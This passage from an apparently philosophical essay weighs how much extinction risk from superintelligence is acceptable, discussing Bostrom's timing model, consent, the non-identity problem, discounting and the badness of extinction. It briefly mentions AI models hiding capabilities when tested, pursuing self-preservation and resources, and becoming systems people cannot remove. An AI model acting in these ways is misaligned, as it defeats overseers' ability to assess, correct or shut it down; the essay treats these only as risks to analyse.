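There are good reasons to doubt that anyone applied such a threshold. The account of it is second-hand and dates from fourteen years after the test, and the physicists' report contains no probability. In a 1991 interview, which undefined314 quotes on Physics Forums, Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, said that Konopinski had shown it was "incredibly impossible" to set the atmosphere on fire. On Bethe's account, the scientists satisfied themselves that it couldn't happen, rather than deciding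 that a three-in-a-million chance was acceptable.

AI developers are in a worse position. The physicists could work out what would have to happen for the catastrophe to occur, assume the worst wherever they were unsure, and show that it still would not occur. No one can yet do this for superintelligence, because no one has a theory that predicts what goals such a system would have.

Regulators in other industries set stricter limits for smaller disasters. Aviation authorities in America and Europe expect airliners to be designed so that a failure that would destroy the plane happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The American nuclear regulator's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core, which need not kill anyone, is one in 10,000 per reactor per year. Aaronson's 2% is 200 times that. It's hard to see why we should accept a higher risk from a machine that might kill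 everyone than from a reactor whose failure would most likely lead to an expensive clean-up.

A limit on risk only helps if someone can tell whether a product meets it. Aircraft engineers can test a valve thousands of times and count the failures, but Häggström thinks the tests AI companies run before a release can't measure risk that reliably. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet once millions of people use it, and a model that can tell it is being tested might hide what it can do. He therefore thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system. He doesn't give a figure for his own Faust parameter, except to say that it is far above 10<sup>-30</sup> and far below the current risk.

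### Acting without a number

The philosopher Henry Shue proposes a way to decide when nobody can calculate the odds of a loss. If three conditions hold, he says, we should ignore probability altogether above a certain minimal level. *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon 2017) sets out these conditions. The possible loss must be massive. It must be significantly likely, which we can know without a precise figure if we understand the mechanism that would cause it and see that the conditions that mechanism needs are building up. And prevention must not cost too much, given the size of the loss and the other important demands on our resources.

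Climate change was the model for acting without a precise probability. Physicists understand how carbon dioxide traps heat, and instruments show the gas accumulating, so a government can act without knowing whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 15%.

Extinction plainly meets the first condition of Shue's test. It is harder to show that AI meets the second. McKinnon lists AI among the less well understood dangers, for which we have far less evidence or reliable theory. Häggström would say that we know enough about the mechanism, because keeping itself running and gathering resources would help a very capable system achieve almost any goal, and models in experiments have already misbehaved despite their makers' efforts. The conditions for it are certainly building up, since the systems get more capable every year. But we have no theory of AI risk as well established as the physics of carbon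 dioxide, and a sceptic can accept Shue's test and deny that AI passes it.

The third condition is the most problematic. People would lose very little if prevention meant going without a few conveniences, but many millions could die if it meant going without a cure for cancer or ageing.

### The case for going ahead

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI will cost lives. He calls the deaths that AI would have prevented a form of murder, which implies that the blame belongs to those who slow AI rather than those who build it.

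Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make extinction risk a respectable subject, makes the more careful argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have drawn. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die too. Bostrom asks only what would be best for people alive today and does not consider future generations in this paper.

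He begins with a choice between building superintelligence at once and never building it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could reverse ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the machine kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy whenever

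(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The highest acceptable risk depends on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to one in three. But the limit stays high even if a gain of the size assumed above is unlikely. Suppose that, if AI doesn't kill everyone, there is only a one-in-ten chance that people get the 1,400 years, and otherwise they get the usual 40. The average is then 176 years, so building superintelligence still raises life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 77%.

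In practice we could also wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make the machine safer, but some people die before it arrives. Bostrom's second model looks for the delay that gives people now alive the most expected years. Some of its answers, by the risk at the start and the speed at which safety research reduces it, are:

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | 5% risk at start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
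|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 10% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 9.4 years | wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | wait 7 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.6 years |

The top row follows from the model's assumptions, though it may look mad. If research never makes the machine safer, a person who waits faces the same gamble later and may die before then. Long waits make sense in this model only when the risk starts high and research reduces it steadily but slowly.

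Bostrom then makes the model more cautious. He lets people care less about the distant future and value each extra year a little less than the one before, since few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. If people discount the future by 3% a year and safety research makes no progress, the best choice at a 50% risk changes from launching now to never launching. If he also assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good, launching now is best again at 50%. When he combines the discounting and the better life with the falling value of extra years, and safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best plan from a 50% starting risk is to wait 8.4 years and then launch with about a 21% chance that everybody dies.

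He suspects that safety research would go fastest once researchers had the finished system to work with. So he suggests moving quickly until it exists, then pausing for months or a few years before putting it to full use. He does not present this as a policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work could move to less careful countries or into military laboratories. Computing power could build up and cause a sudden leap when the pause ended, or a temporary ban could become permanent.

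In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner can run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction every year. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how fast the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units, on a scale where a 1% rise in that income adds 0.01, and AI would make everyone a hundred times richer. If a person who is ten times richer gets a tenth as much from an extra pound, a year of the new life is worth 10.6 units, and the gamble is worth taking up to a 43% chance of extinction. If that person gets only a hundredth as much from the extra pound, a year is worth 6.99 units and the limit drops to 14%. Even infinite wealth would then make a year worth at most 7 units.

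Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality as well, because extra years of life don't lose value as fast as extra cars do, if they lose it at all. The case for a large gamble therefore depends almost entirely on longer life, and a company that promises mainly economic growth can't use Bostrom's numbers to justify one.

### Is delay a kind of killing?

Most people think it is worse to kill than to fail to save. A surgeon may not kill one healthy visitor to save five patients who will die without new organs. If an AI kills everyone, the people who released it will have killed them, at least in the way that a reckless driver kills a pedestrian. A government that delays AI fails to save people from diseases it didn't cause. Bostrom's calculations count a lost year of life the same whether the person was killed or not saved.

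Andreessen could reply that a government that bans AI does more than fail to save people, because it stops others from saving them. If I hold back a lifeguard who is trying to reach a drowning swimmer, I do something much closer to killing the swimmer than if I just stay in my deckchair.

This is a fair point against anyone who thinks that delay does no harm. But if the lifeguard's boat has a one-in-ten chance of exploding and killing everyone on the beach, I may surely hold him back while he repairs the engine, even if the swimmer drowns. Drug regulators do something similar when they keep an untested medicine off the market. Some patients die whom the medicine would have saved, and it's reasonable to complain that the regulator is too slow, but it isn't murder to keep a dangerous product from people who haven't agreed to take it.

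A consequentialist will say that the label doesn't matter and that we should count deaths. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. If superintelligence ended all death on the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to 62 million deaths. The delay would save at least as many lives in expectation if it reduced the chance of extinction by 0.8 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.2%. So even if delay would cause deaths, that could be a poor argument against it.

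Bostrom's timing model gets an average of 40 more years of life by assuming that one person in forty dies each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths. The true number is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. The model's average is right, but its deaths come too early, which makes a short delay look much more harmful than it is. With a 20% risk at the start and progress of 10% a year, the best delay in the model is eight months. With today's actual death rate, the same formula gives about eleven years. That is a little too long, since people's risk of dying rises as they age, but it is probably closer to the right answer than eight months.

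Most of the benefits of AI would still be available after a delay. A 30-year-old who gets a cure for ageing at 40 has lost very little, but her grandfather may have died before it arrived. Deaths like his are the main harm of waiting, and Bostrom accepts that there would be fewer of them if medicine could advance without superintelligence. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that other research would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years.

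If nobody learned how to make AI safer during a pause, the delay would let people die without reducing the risk of extinction. Bostrom and the critics therefore disagree partly about whether safety research works, and how fast, which neither arithmetic nor moral philosophy can settle.

### Who may gamble with other people's lives?

A heart patient decides for himself whether to risk an operation, and a surgeon can't operate against his will, however good the odds. A company building AI that might kill everyone would be making that decision for everyone, including many people who feel no need for the benefits.

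People also have different amounts to lose. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life if it didn't kill them. A launch would raise the life expectancy of a woman of 20 with 60 years ahead of her only if the risk was below 25%. For a man of 80 with eight years left, it would do so at any risk up to 71%. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worse off, such as the old, the sick and the poor, favours an earlier launch. But the old man can't take his chance without making the young woman take it too. At a risk of 50%, a launch would raise his remaining life expectancy from eight years to 14 and cut hers from 60 to 40.

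Bostrom also notes in a footnote that his probability of doom could stand for the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. Average life expectancy is the same whether everyone faces a 97% chance of death or 97% of people certainly die while the rest live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would call the second option acceptable. His model shows that the launch would raise average life expectancy, but that isn't enough to show that anyone may go ahead with it.

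It is also unclear whether people want this gamble for themselves. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström imagines asking the average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doubts they would say 95%, 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey, though some of Bostrom's evidence supports his view. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Bostrom cites this to show that old people still value being alive, but people so reluctant to give up a few months might also be reluctant to risk all the time they have left.

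Even Bostrom's more cautious model may justify too much risk. The model treats each extra year of life as worth less than the one before, but with that adjustment alone, a person should still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double the time they have left. Some people would take that bet, but it would be strange to assume on everyone's behalf that they would.

Häggström, who thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online forum, another critic said the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems and has next to no relevance for policy. A defender of the paper replied that he would not endorse its stance all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more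 plausible view. That seems right. The decision should take into account the interests of people who are dying now, and critics who never mention those interests are considering only one side.

The developers are badly placed to decide for everyone else. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take larger risks. Developers may also hope for profit and a place in history, which the rest of us won't share. The risk they would accept for themselves is therefore a poor guide to the risk a 20-year-old in Lagos should have to bear.

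## What do we owe to people who will live after us?

A 20-year-old in Lagos can at least object to the risks that AI companies take with her life, but her great-great-grandchildren can't, even though some AI disasters would fall mainly on their generation. A catastrophe might kill most people and leave the survivors' descendants few, poor and ill. Or nobody might die, but later generations might live under AI systems that run their economy and government and that they can't control or switch off. In both cases, later people would exist and have to live with the results. Extinction raises separate problems because it would leave no later generations.

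### Why can one generation bind the next?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a permanent asymmetry of power between us and people in the remote future, who will never be able to make our lives better or worse. A weak country, by contrast, can grow strong within a lifetime. If a farmer dams a stream, his neighbour downstream can offer him money, sue him or block his road, but someone born in 2150 can do none of this to us. Future people might ignore our wills and let our monuments fall down, and perhaps that would wrong us, but it gives them nothing to bargain with while we are alive.

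Some philosophers think of justice as a bargain among people who can help or hurt one another. This view implies that we owe remote generations nothing. But it also implies that we owe nothing to a stranger too ill to help or hurt anybody, which is a good reason to reject it.

Later generations can usually undo some of what earlier ones did. They repeal laws, take down dams and rewrite constitutions. An AI system that could prevent its own removal would end this ability, and one generation could then settle how all later ones were governed, even without intending to. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner writes of a "tyranny of the contemporary", in which each generation takes a modest benefit for itself and the burdens on its successors accumulate. Each decision to hand a task to AI might save a little money, but eventually nobody might remember how to do the work without it.

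McKinnon points out that security is a good that extends over time. Freedom from violence today is worth little to someone who can't count on it for most of her future. She concludes that institutions that protect security well must also look after the interests of people not yet born.

### The non-identity problem

The British philosopher Derek Parfit showed in the 1980s that it is hard to explain how we can harm later generations by leaving them a worse world, though it seems obvious that we can. In his best-known example, a community must choose whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. If it depletes them, people will live slightly better for the next two centuries and then much worse for many centuries after that, though their lives will still be worth living.

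Depletion looks wrong, but it is hard to find anyone it makes worse off. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, and if our parents had conceived a month later, or probably even a second later, they would have had a different child. A large policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive. The European Commission has estimated that Erasmus, its student exchange programme, may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would probably not exist if their parents had stayed at home. After a few generations of depletion, nobody alive would have existed under conservation, so none of them can say that conservation would have been better for them.

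The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the non-identity problem to a conflict between the fact that our choices affect who will exist and the person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. If we accept both, depleting resources isn't wrong.

Suppose that a government in 2030 must choose between two AI policies. The fast policy lets companies put AI systems in charge of power grids, banks, courts and ministries before anyone knows how to remove them. The slow policy makes companies wait until someone does. On a scale where 0 is a life barely worth living, people's lives for the first century are worth 85 under the fast policy and 80 under the slow one. After that the systems stop serving people well. Under the fast policy, life falls to 40 and nobody can ever improve it, while under the slow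 policy it stays at 80.

The fast policy would change almost everyone's job, and so would change who has children with whom and when. By 2200 the population would probably be made up of completely different people. Mara, born that year, has a life worth 40. If she complains about the government's choice in 2030, defenders of that choice can answer that she would not have existed without it.

That answer doesn't work against everyone. A child already alive in 2030 would have existed under either policy, so if the systems failed early enough to harm her, she could complain that the decision had made her worse off. A catastrophe that kills billions is also a terrible wrong to the people it kills, even though the survivors' great-grandchildren may owe their existence to it. Slavery likewise wronged the enslaved, whether or not their descendants would otherwise have been born. The problem is most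 serious when the damage comes after everyone alive at the time of the decision has died.

The philosopher David Boonin accepts the surprising conclusion that choices like depletion aren't wrong. He thinks they only seem wrong because in everyday life people who are badly off are usually worse off than they could have been, and we forget that these cases are different. But many people who understand the difference still think depletion is wrong.

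### Can an act be wrong if it is worse for no one?

A simple solution is to drop the person-affecting view and judge outcomes impersonally, by how well people fare, whoever they are. The fast policy is then worse because it results in people with a welfare level of 40 instead of other people with a level of 80.

But impersonal principles can lead to conclusions that are hard to accept when the number of people also changes. Suppose the slow policy would lead to ten billion people with lives worth 80, and the fast one to a trillion people, kept alive by machines, with lives worth 1. Total well-being would be 800 billion under the slow policy and 1,000 billion under the fast one, so anyone who judges outcomes by total well-being must prefer the fast policy, even though the lives it leads to are barely worth living. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion.

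Using average wellbeing instead of the total avoids that problem, but then it is wrong to have a very happy child if everyone else is happier still. The average also rises if we add people in torment to a world where everyone else suffers even more.

Another idea is to count only well-being above some critical level, say 20. A life worth 1 then counts as minus 19, so the population of a trillion is no longer the better one. But a hundred such lives count as minus 1,900, while ten people in agony at minus 100 count as minus 120 each, or minus 1,200 in total. On this view, it would be better to create the ten people in agony than the hundred people whose lives are worth living, which is hard to believe.

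The fast policy still looks bad in the original case, where the numbers are similar. One possible principle is that, if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off. This principle counts against the fast policy without implying anything repugnant, but it doesn't cover changes in population size, which an AI policy would probably cause.

Impersonal principles also don't give Mara a complaint of her own. They imply that the world went worse than it could have, and a government might reasonably legislate on that ground. But a prosecutor could not say that the people responsible had wronged her, and we usually think duties to particular people take priority over a general duty to improve the world.

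### Rights and what people would waive

Perhaps people can violate Mara's rights without making her worse off. The philosopher James Woodward gives the example of an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard, so the refusal saves Smith's life, but the agent has still wronged him.

This fits the AI case well. People may have a right not to live under rulers they can never remove, and that right doesn't seem to depend on how comfortable they are. If Mara has this right, whoever made the systems irremovable may have wronged her, even though she would not exist without those systems.

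Parfit replied that someone who is glad to be alive would waive such a right. When an unconscious patient needs open-heart surgery, the surgeon operates without asking because the patient would surely agree. Mara would surely agree to the fast policy too, if the alternative was never to exist.

But Mara can be glad to exist and still think the government treated her badly. A man whose parents met in a labour camp may be glad to be alive, and nobody would take that as consent to the camp. The surgeon acts for his patient's sake, whereas the government chose the fast policy in 2030 to benefit people who would be dead before Mara was born.

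The rights reply may also condemn too much. Gregory Kavka described a couple who agree to conceive a child and sell it to a rich man as a slave for $50,000. We can say they violate the child's right not to be a slave. But an enslaved couple who can't escape would violate the same right by having a child, and it seems cruel to say they do wrong. Similarly, if being born under AI systems that no one can remove violates a person's rights, every parent in 2200 might seem to do wrong by having a child.

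One answer is that the couple who sell their child exploit it, while the enslaved couple don't. On this view, the companies that profited from the fast policy wronged Mara, but her parents didn't. This answer works less well if the decision-makers gained nothing. A careless government that locked in a bad system by mistake would exploit nobody, but Mara would still have to live under it.

### Complaints from a position

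Contractualists, who ask what principles people could reasonably reject, have a different answer. Scanlon suggests that anyone in a certain position can object to a policy like depletion, such as anyone living in very bad conditions that the policy caused. He says he has no worked-out view, but Rahul Kumar has developed one. We can ask what employers owe their employees without knowing who the employees are, because we ask what any employee has reason to want. Kumar thinks we can do the same for people in the further future. On his view, anyone living then has reason to reject a principle that allows the fast policy. Mara is in that position once she is born, so the policy wronged her.

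Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, doubts that this works. She imagines a health service that can afford only one of two treatments for a painful disease. Treatment A helps its patients more than treatment B helps its own, but no patient is suited to both. If we ask what "a future patient" would want, the answer is A. But a woman whom only B can help has good reason to want B, and it would be strange to complain on her behalf that the service chose it. Martin thinks an adequate description of Mara must likewise include that she would not exist under the slow policy. Her objection then seems to disappear.

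A contractualist could answer that the government in 2030 didn't know who would be born and had to justify itself on the information it had. Martin replies that in the medical case, even if we don't yet know which treatment will suit a sick person, there is a real person who might get either, while the depletion case has no such person.

The philosopher Melinda Roberts would disagree. Before the government chose, Mara's chance of being born was minute under either policy, say one in a trillion in both cases. Her life would be worth 40 under the fast policy and 80 under the slow one, so the slow policy gave her twice the expected well-being. She would almost certainly not have been born under the slow policy, but in 2030 the same was true of the fast one. This reply allows us to say that the fast policy was worse for Mara, but it requires us to compare her prospects at a time when nobody could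 have picked her out from a trillion other possible people.

Even if contractualism condemns the fast policy, it may not show that anybody wronged Mara. Katz's *Contractualism, Person-Affecting Wrongness and the Non-identity Problem* (2018) grants that contractualists can avoid the non-identity problem by reasoning about general principles, but concludes that this makes the act wrong only impersonally. But Hurley and Weinberg, in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, think the problem arises for theories that judge everything by outcomes, and that the victims can count as wronged under theories that start from what each person is owed.

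### Harm as falling below a threshold

The non-identity problem assumes that harming someone means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin questions this with an example in which someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift. If the bar hits you on the head, it has harmed you, even if you would rather have both the injury and the gold than neither.

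Lukas Meyer and others propose a threshold notion of harm, on which we can harm a person by causing her to exist below a certain level of well-being, even if her life is worth living. This counts as harm only if she is in that state because of what we did and, where we could not avoid causing some harm of this kind, we failed to keep it as small as we could. On this view, we compare Mara's life with the life she ought to have, rather than with never having existed.

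A threshold can't be the whole account of harm. A thief who takes a millionaire's new convertible harms her, even though she remains far above any sensible threshold. So we might say that an act harms someone if it makes her worse off than she would have been or leaves her below the threshold. That definition covers the theft, but it may give people who already exist a stronger claim than people who don't exist yet, because one act can harm existing people in both ways.

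Parfit thought no such difference exists. He imagined two medical programmes, one that treats unborn children for a disabling condition and one that persuades women to wait two months before conceiving, so that their children won't have it. If we can afford only one, and each would result in the same number of children without the condition, he thought it made no difference which we cancelled. Otsuka disagrees because he thinks it matters morally whether someone is worse off than she could have been. If he is right, cancelling the treatment is worse, because it leaves particular children worse off. Similarly, it might be worse to condemn a living child to a life under uncontrollable machines than to cause Mara to be born into such a life.

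We also have to decide where to set the threshold. If it requires only that people can meet their basic needs, Mara may be above it, since the systems might keep her healthy and well fed. The American political philosopher John Rawls proposed a more demanding standard, that each generation owes its successors the conditions they need to establish and preserve just institutions. People who can't remove or even correct the systems that govern them don't have those conditions, even if they are well fed.

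Rawls's standard seems to fit best. The main thing wrong with Mara's life is that an earlier generation took away her say in how she is governed. Her scoring 40 when other people might have scored 80 matters less. The threshold and rights replies both explain this better than a sum of well-being does, but if we adopt either, we have to accept that an act can harm or wrong people who have every reason to be glad of it.

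### Can someone have rights before existing?

Most of these replies assume that future people can have rights, or at least claims, against us. Richard De George argued in 1981 that they can't, because future generations don't yet exist and so can't now have anything, including rights.

In his 1974 essay "The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations", Joel Feinberg argued that the beings that can have rights are those that can have interests. We don't know who will be alive in 2200, but we know they will want clean air and will suffer if they don't get it. Feinberg thought this was reason enough to protect their interests in advance, but he denied that merely possible people have a right to be born.

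Meyer answers De George without assuming that people have rights before they exist. Suppose a hiker leaves broken glass in a wood, and six years later a four-year-old girl steps on it. She had no rights when he left it there, but his act violates a right she has when it cuts her foot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that future people will have rights when they exist, determined by their interests then, and that our actions now can affect those interests.

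Sceptics also object that we can't owe anything to individuals we can't identify. But the hiker doesn't need to know who the girl is to know that children could hurt their feet. People have a right to food and safety because they are human, so we can respect those rights without knowing who holds them.

Philosophers who hold the will theory of rights, such as Hillel Steiner, raise a deeper objection. They think that having a right means controlling someone else's duty, with the power to insist on it or waive it. Mara can't release anyone in 2030 from a duty, so on this theory she has no rights against them. On the rival interest theory, a right protects an important interest of its holder, even if the holder can't enforce it. This seems closer to how we think about babies, who can't enforce or waive anything but surely have a right not to be dropped. Will theorists can still say that it is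 wrong to ruin the world for later people, but they have to explain why without appealing to those people's rights.

### Should later deaths count for less?

If later people have claims on us, we still have to decide how much weight to give those claims. Economists usually discount future costs and benefits, counting them for less the later they come. There are several reasons to do this, and people often confuse them.

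Money is worth less later partly because we can invest it now, and partly because our descendants may be richer and need it less. These are reasons to discount future money, but a rich person's death is no less bad than a poor person's.

Uncertainty is another reason to give future harms less weight, since a harm that may never happen matters less than one that certainly will. But this doesn't justify taking a fixed percentage off for each year, because not all predictions get less reliable with distance. For example, a given law is more likely to have changed in 200 years than in two. The danger from irremovable AI systems might fall over time if later engineers find a way to switch them off, or rise if people forget how the systems work. We should estimate these chances directly.

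Pure time preference means giving less weight to people's well-being merely because it comes later. If a decision today will certainly kill someone 200 years from now, then at a discount rate of 3% a year, that death counts for 1/1.03<sup>200</sup>, or about 1/370, of a death today. At that rate, we should let 369 people die 200 years from now to save one person today.

The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, used a discount rate of 0.1% a year to account for the chance that humanity would no longer exist. McKinnon notes that this amounts to a 9.5% risk of extinction within a century. At this rate, a death 200 years away counts for about 82% as much as a death today, because there is an 18% chance that nobody will be alive to die. If we knew that people would still exist then, the death would count in full.

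Developers can't use the risk of extinction from AI to justify a much higher discount rate for harm they might do to later generations, because they would be creating that risk themselves. If there were a 10% chance of extinction every decade, humanity would have only a 12% chance of lasting 200 years, and a death then would count for about an eighth of a death now. Letting developers apply that discount would be like letting someone who may have poisoned his neighbour's well argue that her pension matters less because she may not live to collect it.

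Defenders of pure time preference point out that most people care less about the far future and that democratic governments answer to living voters. But interest rates and savings mainly show how people trade their own spending now against their own spending later. They don't show that it is acceptable to endanger someone else because she will be born later.

A better argument is that we would otherwise have to sacrifice too much. If a sacrifice by us gave each of the next ten thousand generations a benefit one-thousandth as large, the total benefit would be ten times the sacrifice. With that many people to come, we could be morally required to give up nearly everything we have for tiny improvements in their lives.

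We also naturally care more about people close to us, and we are closer to our grandchildren than to people in 2500. This is a reason to favour those we are attached to, but it gives no priority to a stranger in 2050 over a stranger in 2150. And although a father may spend his money on his own daughter rather than someone else's, he may not endanger the other girl to give his daughter a treat.

Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey, Rawls and Parfit disagreed about much else, but all rejected pure time preference. To see why, suppose someone in 1626 had discounted future deaths at 3% a year. He would have treated one death in his own time as worse than 136,000 deaths today. If we use the same rate, the death of eight billion people a little over 770 years from now matters less than a single death today.

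The worry about sacrifice is serious, but we can meet it by limiting what anyone has to give up, while still holding that later people matter as much as we do. Rawls thought that once a society has secure just institutions, it has to maintain them for its successors but doesn't have to save any more. On this view, we needn't impoverish ourselves to make people in 2200 richer, but it would be wrong to build something that takes away their institutions, even if it made us a little better off.

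### How far does the law recognise future people?

In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled part of the country's climate law unconstitutional. The law limited emissions up to 2030 but did too little to say what would happen afterwards. The court held that this pushed most of the burden into later years, when the government might have to restrict people's freedom drastically to meet its goals. It upheld the rights of living people, some of them very young. It said that unborn people and future generations do not yet have fundamental rights of their own, though the German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for their sake too.

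The same reasoning could apply to AI that nobody can remove, because a young person can complain now about a decision that will take away her freedom to choose later. But Mara could benefit only indirectly, from a case that somebody else brought.

The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations go further, treating future generations as holders of human rights and setting out the duties states have towards them. But a group of experts adopted the principles, in February 2023, and no state has to follow them. Governments adopted the United Nations Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, together with the broader Pact for the Future. The declaration commits them to take account of the needs and interests of people who do not yet exist, but it isn't a treaty and nobody can enforce it in court.

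In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change, at the request of the UN General Assembly. It found that states have binding duties to protect the climate, and that a state that breaks them may have to repair the damage. It treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting those duties rather than as a separate source of rights that a future person could claim. The opinion isn't binding, but the treaties and customary rules it interprets are.

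None of these four texts creates criminal liability. They deal with what states should do, and a court relying on them could at most order a government to change its policy or pay for damage. A company director who knowingly left later generations under the control of machines they couldn't remove would not commit a crime under any of them.

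## If humanity died out, who would have been wronged?

Mara, the woman born in 2200 under AI systems that nobody can remove, would exist and could complain about them. If AI killed everyone in 2035, neither Mara nor anyone else would exist in 2200. Few people would deny that the killing had wronged the about eight billion people who died. A further question is whether it would also have wronged the children they would have had, those children's descendants, and perhaps humanity itself. The answer affects how much worse it is to risk killing everyone than to risk killing nearly everyone.

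### Is killing everyone much worse than killing almost everyone?

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would leave 80 million people who could have children and rebuild. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, which accounts for nearly all the deaths, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". According to McKinnon, his reasons included the experiences future people would have and the progress they would make in knowledge, especially in non-religious ethics.

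*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that Parfit was right about most people. About 2,300 members of the public and students answered a version of his question that used 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. They ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in the expected order then said which step was worse, from nobody dying to 80% or from 80% to everyone.

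Other participants got a different version of the scenario. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, any surviving humanity would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the share who thought the second step was worse. Its last column comes from a separate study of 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

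| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Anyone who counts only deaths will say the first step is worse, since it kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills 1.6 billion. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on those deaths because they sympathize with the victims. This would explain why Britons were almost twice as likely to regard extinction as uniquely bad when it happened to zebras rather than humans. The sterility result is less certain, because the effect was smaller among Americans and could have been due to chance.

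The answers also depended on how good a future people had in mind, which makes sense. But the last version was close to a leading question, because it described a future without sadness. That is a lot to lose, and most people don't expect it. In a separate American sample, the average participant thought the future would be about as good as the present.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that Americans most strongly endorsed three reasons why extinction would be bad: the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. About two-thirds of Americans and 70% of Chinese participants said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. A typical jury would therefore probably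 care about the lost future, but would think mainly about the people who died.

### How much do lives that never begin count for?

On the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, Parfit's answer follows from arithmetic. In 2013 Bostrom gave a conservative estimate that humanity could have at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length, more than a million for each person now alive. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, as Häggström calculates, or 8,000 if we count only the living. He calls the larger figure an expected death toll, though nearly all of these people would never have been born.

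Using these numbers in a criminal trial would produce strange results. The eight billion people the AI killed would account for less than a millionth of the loss. A technician whose work raised the chance of extinction by one in a billion would have caused an expected loss of 10 million lives, roughly the number of soldiers who died in the First World War.

The same arithmetic could also justify the developers' work. If advanced AI added five percentage points to the risk of extinction but removed six by preventing pandemics and nuclear war, building it would be better on the total view, and the case would be stronger the more future lives were at stake. Condemning the developers on these grounds therefore requires estimating both effects over a very long period.

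Bostrom also gives much larger estimates, for futures in which people settle other galaxies or live as software. Häggström notes that under some of these estimates, even the 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of extinction that he would dismiss means an expected loss of trillions of lives.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every way of dealing with such tiny probabilities, including ignoring them, has implausible consequences. In its example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and he offers 100 years at 99.8%. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only a tenth of a per cent, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket offers 10<sup>50,000</sup>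 years with a probability of less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>, so you will almost certainly die that night.

Any theory of how to value risky prospects must go wrong somewhere in this story. Under a reckless theory, every swap is acceptable, and so is giving up any certain good, however great, for a minute chance of something big enough. Under a timid theory, you may refuse one of the swaps, which means that avoiding a tiny drop in probability can matter more than any increase in the prize, however large. The only alternative is to deny that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C.

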